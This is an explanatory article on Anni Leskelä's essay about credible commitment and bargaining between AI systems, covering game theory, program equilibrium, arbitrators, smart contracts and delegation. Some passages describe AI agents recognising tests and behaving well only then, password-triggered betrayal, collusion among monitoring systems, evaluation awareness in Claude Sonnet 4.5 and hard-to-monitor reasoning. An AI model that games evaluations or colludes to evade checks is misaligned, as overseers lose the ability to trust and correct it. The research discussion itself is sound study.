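# Anni Leskelä on commitment, credibility and bargaining among AI systems

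## The 2020 essay and the problem of commitment between AI systems

An agent makes a credible commitment when it binds its future conduct in a way that others have good reason to believe. When a buyer signs a contract, for example, the seller ships the goods because a court would make the buyer pay. Economists and political scientists study such commitments because many bargains, from ordinary trade to peace treaties, fall through without them. In 2020 Anni Leskelä asked whether advanced AI systems could make promises and threats that other AI systems would have reason to believe. Leskelä studied philosophy and neuroscience at the University of Helsinki and was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

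The essay considers a future with transformative AI, meaning AI capable of changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Leskelä also assumes a multipolar scenario, in which there are several powerful AI systems, none of them can dominate the rest, and no authority stands above them all. Leskelä mostly leaves aside the separate question of whether AI systems could make commitments to humans.

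Leskelä published the essay in two versions, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) on the online forum LessWrong and *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* on CLR's own site. They make the same arguments, mostly in the same sentences, but the CLR version's introduction is slightly more pessimistic. There Leskelä adds that commitments make threats more feasible and could therefore destroy value for almost any set of goals, and that the outcome could be disastrous without stable agreements. In the LessWrong version, Leskelä writes only that such agreements might prevent some of the worst cases.

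### Why binding oneself can pay

Leskelä's example of a commitment mechanism, a way of binding oneself that others can see, comes from the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Jesse Clifton, also of CLR, gives the usual payoffs and uses the game to model bargaining between AI systems in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff, and the second is driver B's.

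| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where A swerves and B goes straight and one where the roles are reversed, and the game doesn't determine which one the drivers will reach. In a third stable outcome, each driver goes straight at random one time in ten. Swerving and going straight then both have an average payoff of −0.1, so neither driver gains by changing, and they crash in one meeting out of a hundred.

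If A throws the steering wheel out of the window and B sees it go, B can lose 1 by swerving or 10 by going straight, so B swerves. By giving up the option to swerve, A raises its payoff from an average of −0.1 to a certain +1.

If B doesn't see A commit, A gains nothing. B still goes straight one time in ten, so A's average is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. A also risks a larger loss if B is bolder than expected. If B goes straight three times in ten, A averages −2.3, whereas swerving every time would have averaged −0.3. Clifton remarks that a driver has less reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver cannot see it happen.

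The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the power to constrain an opponent in bargaining may depend on the power to bind oneself. For example, a house buyer might make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit a large sum if the price goes above a certain figure. The seller then cannot talk the buyer above that figure, however rich the buyer is and however much the buyer wants the house. The restriction would normally look like a handicap, but here it is an advantage, provided that the seller knows about the bet and the buyer cannot get out of it.

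Leskelä cites Schelling once, for the claim that credible commitments can stabilise agreements from which everyone gains and can also make threats more efficient. Both effects come from removing the option to back out later. Clifton describes a threat in which the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it has to carry out the threat, while the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat only hurts the threatener, so a target who thinks ahead will refuse. But if the target sees that the threatener can no longer back down, it has to choose between losing 5 and losing 10. Similarly, a buyer who has promised to pay on delivery gains nothing by paying once they have the goods, so a seller who foresees this won't ship them unless something binds the buyer. Better means of commitment therefore help both traders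 and extortionists, though this may not hold for the particular means available.

### What states cannot promise each other

Leskelä draws on international relations to describe what can happen when parties lack reliable means of commitment. A standard line of theory, for which Leskelä cites the political scientists Robert Powell, David Lake and Sebastian Rosato, holds that states find it hard to avoid conflict indefinitely, mainly because they cannot reliably commit to peaceful agreements, even ones they would all prefer to war. In such a commitment problem, the parties would all gain from an agreement but cannot trust one another to keep it.

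A shift in power illustrates the commitment problem. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. This year A would win with a probability of 70%. War is worth 60 to A (70 minus the 10 lost in fighting) and 20 to B, so a lasting split of 70 to 30 would leave each 10 better off than war. But B is arming, and next year the odds will reverse. War will then be worth 60 to B, so B will accept nothing less than 60, leaving A with 40 at most. Ignoring what A might earn from the land in the meantime, A does better to fight now for an expected 60 than to sign a treaty and end up with 40. B would gladly promise today never to reopen the settlement, since the split gives B more than a war this year would, but nothing will hold B to that promise once it is stronger.

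The commitment problem also harms states in peacetime. Leskelä lists arms races, monitoring and other preparations for possible hostility, as well as trade that doesn't happen because the parties lack binding contracts.

How much of war is due to commitment problems is open to dispute. Clifton starts from three explanations the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for why rational states would fight: they cannot commit to a settlement, they have private information and reason to misrepresent it, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide. Clifton sets the third aside with an example adapted from Powell. If both sides trusted a simulator that estimated each one's chance of winning, they could award the whole territory by a lottery with those odds and avoid the losses of a war. That leaves commitment and private information, whereas Leskelä mostly emphasises commitment.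 The lottery example somewhat supports Leskelä's emphasis, though, because the loser still has to honour the result.

### Three kinds of agent

AI systems in a multipolar scenario could be in the same position as states, with several powers and no law above them. Leskelä hopes they might be much better than states at making commitments, and could then avoid the usual failures of diplomacy. Clifton gives some reasons to expect this. AI systems may be relatively transparent to one another, may be able to modify themselves, and may build sophisticated commitment devices or enter into contracts monitored by computers.

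The case for AI looks weaker when the comparison is with individual humans. Humans share an evolutionary history that has strongly adapted them to social coordination. Leskelä suggests that this could make them much better at credibility and honesty than AI systems trained independently of one another, and credits the point to conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2019. Clifton mentions one such adaptation, visible anger, which signals that a person will retaliate even to their own detriment. Behaviour in the Ultimatum Game fits the idea. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People typically turn down unfair splits even though they lose their share by refusing, so a proposer who knows this has a reason to offer more, even without a contract.

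AI systems would not share such an inheritance, and Leskelä expects their minds to differ from one another far more than human minds do. So they could surpass both humans and states at commitment, or do worse than both while being more capable than either at nearly everything else. Leskelä offers no data for this comparison, and hardly any existed in 2020. The pessimistic half also assumes, as Leskelä states openly, that the systems come from very different methods or circumstances. Two AI systems with similar designs and training might understand each other much more easily.

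### The essay's place in CLR's research

CLR was already discussing these questions before the essay. In CLR's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton set out to find ways of preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems, including war, coercion and slow mutual damage. One of its main parts concerns credibility, which Clifton defines as whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Leskelä took up two of the agenda's open questions almost directly: how AI might make credibility harder to achieve, and how far an agent's credibility depends on whether others can interpret its inner workings. Clifton also warned that research on the subject could backfire by making threats more effective.

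Leskelä had commented on drafts of the agenda, and Clifton cites an unpublished 2019 paper by Leskelä about using simulations to learn about distant civilisations. Many of the essay's first ideas came from a Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) workshop that year. According to CLR's *Our plans for 2020*, it held three workshops in 2019, in Berlin, the San Francisco Bay Area and near London, and circulated nine internal papers among the participants.

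The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists the essay as public research in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. By then CLR's main theme had shifted somewhat. Its researchers were asking whether the developers of different AI systems could agree on certain features of those systems in advance, so that the systems would not bargain from clashing assumptions or aim for incompatible outcomes. The game of Chicken illustrates the second danger, since both drivers can aim for a stable outcome and still crash if they aim for different ones. CLR was also starting to run experiments on bargaining among AI systems that learn by trial and error.

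Leskelä promised further work on what credible commitments would lead to in various AI scenarios, whether minds built from separable modules could compete with other designs, and how cooperation can last when only some agents can communicate credibly. None of this work seems to have appeared under Leskelä's name. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists only this essay on its page of Leskelä's writings, and its *Team* page no longer includes Leskelä. Some of the work may have stayed internal, as much of CLR's did; in its 2020 review, CLR described its successes that year as mostly long-term capacity and internal progress. CLR continued to work on the subject, and credible commitments are again central to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a later programme on making bargaining between AI systems safer.

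### What counts as commitment ability

Leskelä's central term is commitment ability, the extent to which an agent can give others a model of its future behaviour that "matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions". The model can be probabilistic or conditional, so "I will swerve nine times out of ten" and "I will disarm if you do" both qualify if they are true and the others come to believe them. An agent may be wrong about itself, but Leskelä asks only that such errors be small enough not to disturb the bargaining.

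In ordinary usage, to commit is to tie one's hands. Leskelä acknowledges that her definition is broader and chooses it because it captures transparency in general. It has some odd consequences in Chicken. A driver who fully intends to swerve, and whose intention everyone can read, has excellent commitment ability and will lose to any opponent who takes advantage of it. A driver who bluffs successfully wins without having shown any commitment ability, because the opponent's model of the driver is false. To profit from commitment ability in Chicken, an agent must also be able to tie its hands by settling on going straight and sticking to it. However, the broad definition also covers part of Fearon's second cause of war, because how long a state would really hold out is private information about its future behaviour.

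Leskelä gives a counterexample in a footnote. An agent can be honest about its own intentions and still leave out something it knows about the world, or about a process that it started earlier and that now runs separately from it. For example, an AI system might release a program that will attack a rival's computers next month, then sincerely promise never to attack them. The rival would have an accurate model of the agent and still suffer the attack. Leskelä concedes that this goes against the spirit of commitment but declines to tighten the definition, because requiring agents to hide no relevant context would be impossibly strict. Even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs might matter, in ways that nobody could predict or feasibly map out. That is a fair reason to leave the definition alone, but it means that an agent can have perfect commitment ability in Leskelä's sense and still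 be a dangerous partner.

Leskelä then names three properties that a way of committing should have if it is to matter widely among future AI systems.

The first is what Leskelä calls general programmability, meaning that it should work for a wide range of contracts. Many commitments are easy only because of particular circumstances. For example, geography makes some military strategies credible and others not. Lending an expensive camera to a sibling also feels safer than lending it to a stranger, which Leskelä attributes to siblings expecting to deal with each other often. A reader on LessWrong objected that a sibling is simply more trustworthy. Leskelä's point holds under either explanation, because a stranger would lack the sibling's credibility.

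The second property is that the method does not depend on a particular AI design, or at least suits the direction AI development seems to be heading. A method that works only for programs with short, readable code is of little use if powerful systems turn out to be enormous neural networks.

The third is the amount of resources needed to verify a commitment. The agents could use those resources for something else, so they will verify only if the agreement is worth more to them than the alternative. Throwing out the steering wheel takes few resources and works for drivers of any design, but it can express only one commitment.

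Leskelä examines six ways of committing: inspection by the other party, inspection by a jointly built arbitrator, inspection by a network of peers, automatic devices, delegates and reputation. Leskelä writes that none of them obviously has all three properties.

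## Commitments that rest on inspection: the other party, an arbitrator, a network of peers

### Programs that read each other

The most direct way to learn whether an agent will keep a promise is to inspect its workings. Leskelä writes that in early discussions of AI safety, people often assumed AI systems could inspect one another. Researchers expected advanced AI to be built from a theory of intelligence, so its design might be compact enough for a similarly intelligent system to read its source code and work out what it would do.

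The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1, though each would earn 3 if both cooperated. If they play only once, a promise to cooperate changes nothing, because each would gain by breaking it.

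In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a computer program, which reads the other player's program and then makes the move. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The codes match, so both players earn 3. If A instead submits a program that defects, B's program finds a mismatch and defects too, so A earns 1. No other change would earn A more than 1. The promise to cooperate is credible because a player can break it only by submitting different code, and the other program will detect the difference.

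But CliqueBot is brittle because it defects even against a program that differs from it only in the name of one variable. In 2022 Andrew Critch and colleagues described a sturdier program, DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. When two copies meet, a short enough proof that they cooperate would make both cooperate, since each would find it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a statement is provable if one can prove that the statement would be true if it were provable. So if the programs may search for long enough proofs, both find one and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have confirmed this with a computer-checked proof.

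*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends program equilibrium to games with private information, which can also lead to war. In the paper's example, one country offers another a split of some territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers little, and a strong opponent will refuse and fight. An inspection would reveal the army's strength, but it would also reveal which of two places is the opponent's weak point. Suppose the first country gains 2 from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 3 from an attack on the other place. Guessing has an average payoff of −0.5, so it won't attack without an inspection. After an inspection, it could attack and gain 2 for certain. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

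DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side use a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program is committed to the agreed split and to not exploiting what it learns. They prove that, without a mediator, such programs can sustain any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it. They present the result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the abilities these programs require.

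Of Leskelä's three tests, readable programs do very well on the range of contracts, because code can state almost any condition. The resources needed for verification vary: CliqueBot only has to compare two texts, while DupocBot has to run a search that is finite but, as Duclaux and colleagues note, impractical. They instead used proofs to work out how the programs behave.

### Why AI systems may be harder to read

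Leskelä doubts that the method suits the AI that people actually build. By 2020 most progress came from training systems by trial and error in ever larger environments, with little new understanding of how intelligence works. The resulting systems may be as messy and opaque as human brains, even to one another. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on agents that learn to make commitments, likewise warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

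Developers could try to build systems that are easier to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many models can usually do the same predictive task, so some are probably simple enough to understand. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence, especially under competition, where an agent that accepts limits on its design may fall behind. Developers could also build a mind from separate modules and inspect each one. But an agent could still use trustworthy modules for an untrustworthy purpose, much as a fraudster can use an honest accountant.

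Even a fully readable agent could launch a delayed attack on a rival's computers before an inspection and still pass. Checking everything it had done beforehand would take a lot of resources. An agent that is more capable than its inspector, or that just knows one of the inspector's blind spots, might also be able to hide its intentions within what the inspector examines.

Leskelä also separates explaining an agent's decisions from predicting its conduct. Suppose an inspector finds that an agent kept its last ten treaties because it valued the trade they brought. That explains the ten decisions, but the inspector still doesn't know what the agent would do if breaking the eleventh offered a larger reward than any it had seen before.

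Leskelä nevertheless thinks that inspection could become feasible later. Advanced AI systems might understand intelligence better than human researchers do and redesign themselves to be simpler, partly so that others would trade with them. In that case, early systems would be poor at commitment despite being superhuman at other things, and their redesigned successors would be good at it. Leskelä adds that a compact design wouldn't guarantee readability, since there may be many ways to implement the same principles. The forecast also implies that the early period is the dangerous one, because if unreliable bargaining led to a serious conflict then, AI systems might never reach the period when transparency could help.

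### Testing an agent instead of reading it

Two comments on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggest possible ways around the need to read an agent's mind. One commenter suggests that two neural networks could exchange code without having to understand each other. Each could then run the other in invented scenarios that offer an opportunity for betrayal and see what it does.

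This works only if the agent can't tell a test from a real interaction. Suppose an agent that plans to betray its partner recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Its chance of passing ten tests is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the inspector will probably catch it. If it recognises 99%, it passes all ten about 90% of the time. An inspector with the code could run thousands of tests, but they would help only if the agent's lapses were independent. An agent that betrays its partner only after receiving a password from an accomplice would pass every test that didn't include the password.

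Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of the point. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both defect. Tests are one of their examples, since an agent can change its behaviour outside the test set unnoticed. Partial information can still help. In their simulations with eight fixed programs, more transparency generally led to more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where transparency was low. But they warn that AI systems that humans have set to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

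The worry about tests is a practical one for recent AI models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. To audit the model before release, Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware that it was being evaluated. This required some access to the model's internals, which testing it in scenarios was supposed to make unnecessary.

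The other commenter is more optimistic about inspection. They argue that an advanced AI may be able to verify another large neural network's commitment by examining the network, because scrutinising a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. They think this is at least somewhat likely to work by default, perhaps even without much information about how the other network was trained.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, gives this reply mixed support so far. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift a year earlier. Meanwhile, models are becoming harder to judge from the outside. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's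 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already monitors models in production with tools that read their internal activity, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

All of this concerns human researchers with full access to models their own companies trained. The commenter had in mind a more capable inspector, which could do better but would also face a more capable agent that might be hiding something on purpose. It is therefore still unclear whether checking is easier than hiding, and the experience of 2026 is a reason not to assume that it is.

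### Language models that submit code

An opaque system could also write a short, readable program and let that program act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied whether language models can play games through such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. So models can read strategic code fairly well, although nobody had written these strategies to fool a reader.

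They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for each other to read. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each model saw its opponent's last program and rewrote its own. Some models had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive models wrote misleading code, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

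The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple reciprocal strategies, such as cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Such strategies can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if neither player sees any code, so the experiment is weak evidence that inspection produced the cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 experiment in which transparent agents trained by trial and error failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

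The rules of the experiment also guaranteed that only the submitted program made the moves. Outside the laboratory, an AI system could submit an honest program and then act against it through another channel, so its partner would still need a reason to believe that the program was in control.

### An arbitrator

If agents cannot read each other, a much more capable system might be able to read them all. Leskelä imagines several agents of similar ability building such an arbitrator together, so that none of them can secretly bias it. Its only goal would probably be to judge whether agents mean what they commit to. Leskelä does not give it the role of punishing anyone, because a system strong enough to enforce laws on everyone would end the multipolar scenario.

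Leskelä suggests three possible builders. AI companies or safety organisations could start the project because they see the long-term benefit. AI systems could set it up themselves, though they would already have to communicate and agree that it was worthwhile. An agent that some of the others trust more than usual could also offer the service in return for security and resources, but this would lose the protection of joint construction because the agent would have other goals.

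An arbitrator could handle almost any contract and wouldn't require agents to share a design, but it is unclear how much more capable than the agents it would have to be. Leskelä points out that humans, with about 86 billion neurons, still mostly fail to understand the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302. A commenter objected that researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, so they can't run its brain on a computer. The objection is a good one because agents that submitted to an arbitrator could hand over their complete networks, so the comparison with the worm is weak evidence of how hard the arbitrator's task would be. Leskelä expects the arbitrator to look at more than the network anyway, including an agent's origins and history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

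Another commenter asked whether building such an arbitrator amounts to creating a singleton, meaning a single power with no rival. As designed, it doesn't, because the arbitrator only gives opinions and agents can ignore them. But the arbitrator would be well placed to become one. It would have to stay far more capable than every other agent, so it would have to keep growing as they did, using resources they provided. It could also shut an agent out of most trade by declining to vouch for it. And the agents couldn't verify that it would stay within its role, since an agent able to read a far more capable mind would hardly need an arbitrator to read its equals. They would have to rely on having built it properly.

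Leskelä thinks the main weakness is that running the arbitrator could take more resources than the additional agreements are worth, but suggests that this may not matter in the long run. If agents eventually stop finding the arbitrator worth funding, it could be because they have already made most of the valuable commitments and cooperation is secure. If bargaining still failed often, they would have more to gain from preventing the failures.

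That doesn't follow without a further assumption about the amounts. If the remaining failures cost the agents 40 a year and the arbitrator costs 60, nobody will pay for it and the agents will go on losing 40. Their refusal shows only that the arbitrator would save them less than it costs. Even if the failures cost 100, the arbitrator wouldn't be worth paying for if it could prevent only half of that loss.

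Agents might also fail to fund an arbitrator worth having. Suppose ten agents each lose 10 a year to failed bargains, and an arbitrator that costs 60 would prevent all of the losses. Each agent could pay 6 and come out 4 ahead. But the arbitrator can't verify anyone's promise to contribute until it is built, so the agents need some other reason to trust one another to fund it. Charging for each verification would help cover the running costs, but not the construction.

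### A network of peers

Leskelä's alternative requires fewer resources because it uses trust that already exists. Some agents will understand each other better than others do. In Leskelä's example, A and B trust each other because they have many modules in common, and B and C do because of a shared history. A and C have no such connection, but B can vouch for each of them to the other. Agents in a larger network could also sell one another assessments alongside their other work, so nobody would have to build a central system.

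B will presumably want something in return. Leskelä points to the Myerson value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing gains among players who can cooperate only along certain links. To calculate it, one imagines the players joining a group one at a time, in every possible order. Each player gets the average amount its arrival adds to what the group's connected members can earn.

Suppose A and C could make a deal worth 12. With only the links A–B and B–C, the deal needs all three agents, so whoever arrives last adds the whole 12. Each agent comes last in two of the six possible orders and so gets 4. If A and C could trust each other directly, B's arrival would add nothing, so A and C would get 6 each and B would get 0.

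B therefore loses 4 if A and C learn to trust each other, so it has a reason to keep them apart. If B is paid only when a deal goes through, it also has a reason to vouch for agents it doubts. Competition reduces B's bargaining power. If a fourth agent, D, could also vouch for both A and C, the Myerson value would give A and C 5 each and leave B and D with 1 each. But the Myerson value is a standard of fair division, and agents that actually bargain might agree on a different split.

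Long chains of trust are less useful than short ones. Leskelä writes that trust is largely transitive, so A can rely on C if A trusts B and B trusts C. But if each link independently has a 0.9 probability of being sound, the probability that the whole chain is sound is 0.81 with two links and 0.59 with five. Each intermediary also takes a share. Assume that the agents divide the 12 by the Myerson value if the deal holds, and that A alone bears a loss if it fails.

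| Links between A and its partner | Chance that the chain is sound | A's share | Largest loss at which A still gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 6 | 54 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2 | 2.9 |

With one intermediary, A can still reasonably risk losing more than the whole deal is worth, but with four it should refuse unless betrayal would hurt it only slightly. Such a network could support many small trades between distant agents, but a disarmament treaty would need short chains or very strong links.

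Leskelä calls the proposal a rough sketch and considers its application to realistic scenarios shaky, because the links between agents depend mostly on which agents happen to exist. Human developers could deliberately create more links, for example by giving different systems common components. Some agents already belong to the same family of models, which could help them understand each other. But if A trusts B because they share modules, they may also share a blind spot, and a deception by C that fools B would probably fool A too.

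## Commitments that rest on devices, delegates and reputation

Agents can also make credible commitments without examining one another's minds. An agent can leave the decision to a machine simple enough for anyone to predict, or to a delegate who wants to do what the agent has promised. Or it can keep enough promises that others expect it to keep the next one.

### Automatic devices

Leskelä's main example of an automatic device is a nuclear control system that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War. Sensors alone could trigger retaliation, with hardly any human involvement. An enemy might doubt that leaders whose country was already lost would order a strike that could no longer save it. With an automatic system, the enemy only has to believe that the machine exists and works. Leskelä also mentions companies that invest irreversibly in one strategy and armies that mobilise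 troops at such expense that they cannot afford to recall them. An observer can predict what will happen from a few physical or financial facts.

The Soviet system was a weaker deterrent than it could have been because, as Leskelä remarks in a footnote, the authorities hardly mentioned it to outsiders. An enemy who didn't know about it would plan as if it didn't exist, while the Soviet Union would still run the risk of an accidental launch. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that in theory the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player observes the first move with even slight noise. A second player who already expects a certain move will attribute an unexpected signal to error, so the first player gains nothing by committing to a different move. But *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, an experiment that varied the quality of the signal,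 found no support for this result among experienced players, so devices that others can see fairly well may still work.

Mistakes are another danger. According to Leskelä, unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons. If an automatic system has a 1% chance each year of mistaking a harmless event for an attack, the chance of at least one false launch over 50 years is about 40%. A less sensitive trigger would make fewer mistakes, but the enemy might then find a way to attack without setting it off. To choose the trigger well, the builders have to know what the other side's attacks, exercises, accidents and everyday behaviour would look like. Leskelä expects this to be harder among AI systems, which could differ from one another much more than states do.

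A simple device is usually easy to verify and works for agents of any design, but it can implement very few contracts. "If you attack, I will attack" needs one sensor and one response, which is partly why such devices suit threats. An agreement to share research in good faith would need a device that can detect good faith. An intelligent agent may also be able to make a genuine-looking device fail by manipulating its surroundings, for example by controlling its power supply.

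### Smart contracts

Software can express more. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can change it. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player 0. Before playing, each deposits 2 with a smart contract, which will give a defector's deposit to the other player. The payoffs become:

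| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four games, including this one, using contracts that made payments depend on the players' actions. Without any mechanism to help them cooperate, the models consistently defected. Of the four kinds of mechanism tested, contracts and mediators (third parties that play on behalf of anyone who delegates to them) were the most effective. But the experiment guaranteed that payments would follow the players' actual moves.

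Outside an experiment, a smart contract controls only the funds and code on its blockchain. Suppose an AI system deposits 100 and promises not to attack a rival's computers. If an attack would gain it 500, the deposit won't stop it. Enforcing the contract also requires knowing whether an attack took place and who was responsible. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that ordinary smart contracts cannot assess complex results and need an outside judge, and suggests using AI systems for this. The parties must then trust the judge, though less than they would have to trust Leskelä's arbitrator, because the judge assesses finished work rather than an intention.

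Blockchains have already exposed some weaknesses of such commitments. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe how the operators who order transactions can read other agents' commitments before they take effect. An operator can simulate the outcome and insert its own transaction just before or after, at the other agents' expense. Agents can also give a contract false information, which it will then act on. Many systems rely on detecting and penalising violations afterwards, which fails if a violation pays much more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

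A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that an agent could use a blockchain to commit itself to a particular neural network. Others could then verify that network's behaviour without worrying that the agent would later modify itself or hand over to a successor. They would still need evidence that the agent was running that network. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that cryptographic proofs could provide this evidence for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, though the computation then took 10 to 20 times longer. The proofs would cover only what the agent did through the blockchain contract, so it could use a different network for everything else.

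A newer proposal, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), extends automatic enforcement to actions outside the blockchain. It places an agent in a sealed software environment called the Airlock, where the agent can act only through the tools named in its contract. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with every clause. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

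In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address it found in a malicious email. The Airlock blocks both actions because no valid proof exists for either, without having to detect the agent's motive or the email's deception. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency €300 without asking the family.

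Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. For judgments such as hotel ratings, they also have to agree on an expert, which could be an AI model with a fixed prompt.

Leskelä thought that automatic mechanisms probably couldn't represent most interesting contracts. Proof-carrying contracts are a good reason to doubt this. They can include any clause the parties can state precisely, and they work for agents of any design. The agent has to find the proofs, which is the hard part, and the Airlock only checks them. But the contracts bind only what an agent does through the Airlock. A powerful AI system with its own computers and factories could bind one copy of itself this way and act freely through the others. The method therefore looks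 promising for hiring and trade between AI agents, but a peace treaty between independent AI powers would have to cover everything each of them could do.

### Strategic delegation

An agent can also appoint a delegate whose own incentives favour keeping the commitment. Economists call this strategic delegation. Schelling gave the example of extortionists who employ sadists to collect their money. Victims might expect an ordinary extortionist to shrink from violence once the threat had failed, but not a sadist.

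The economist John Vickers applied the idea to companies in 1985 in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*. One company has a market to itself, and another is deciding whether to enter. If it enters, the incumbent can fight it with a price war or accommodate it by sharing the market. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Entrant | Incumbent's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 10 |
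| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 3 | 4 |

The owner would like to threaten a price war, but once the entrant is in the market, the owner earns 1 by fighting and 4 by accommodating. The entrant expects the owner to accommodate and enters, so the owner gets 4. If the owner instead appoints a manager whose pay depends only on holding the market, that manager would fight. The entrant therefore stays out, and the owner gets 10 without a price war.

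Leskelä credits Fershtman and Judd with an example of this kind, in which a manager is responsible only for keeping the company in the market. But their 1987 paper, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, mainly studies companies that already compete, and Vickers's *Delegation and the theory of the firm* fits the entry game better. Fershtman and Judd also show that whether owners want a more aggressive manager depends on how companies compete. Owners reward managers for producing more than would maximise profit when companies compete by choosing how much to produce, but when they compete on price, owners pay managers less for extra sales than those sales add to profit, which makes the managers less eager to undercut rivals. Vickers notes that the companies that pursue maximum profit do not always earn it. *Entry Deterrence and Strategic Delegation* shows that the manager doesn't have to ignore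 profit completely, because an incumbent may be able to keep a rival out by paying its manager for a mixture of profit and market share.

The arrangement deters the entrant only if it believes the manager has an incentive to fight. If it thinks the manager will fight with probability p, entering is worth 3 − 4p on average, so it stays out only if p is above 75%. The owner also has a reason to undermine the arrangement. If the entrant comes in anyway, the owner would gain 3 by overruling the manager, or could secretly promise the manager a bonus for accommodating.

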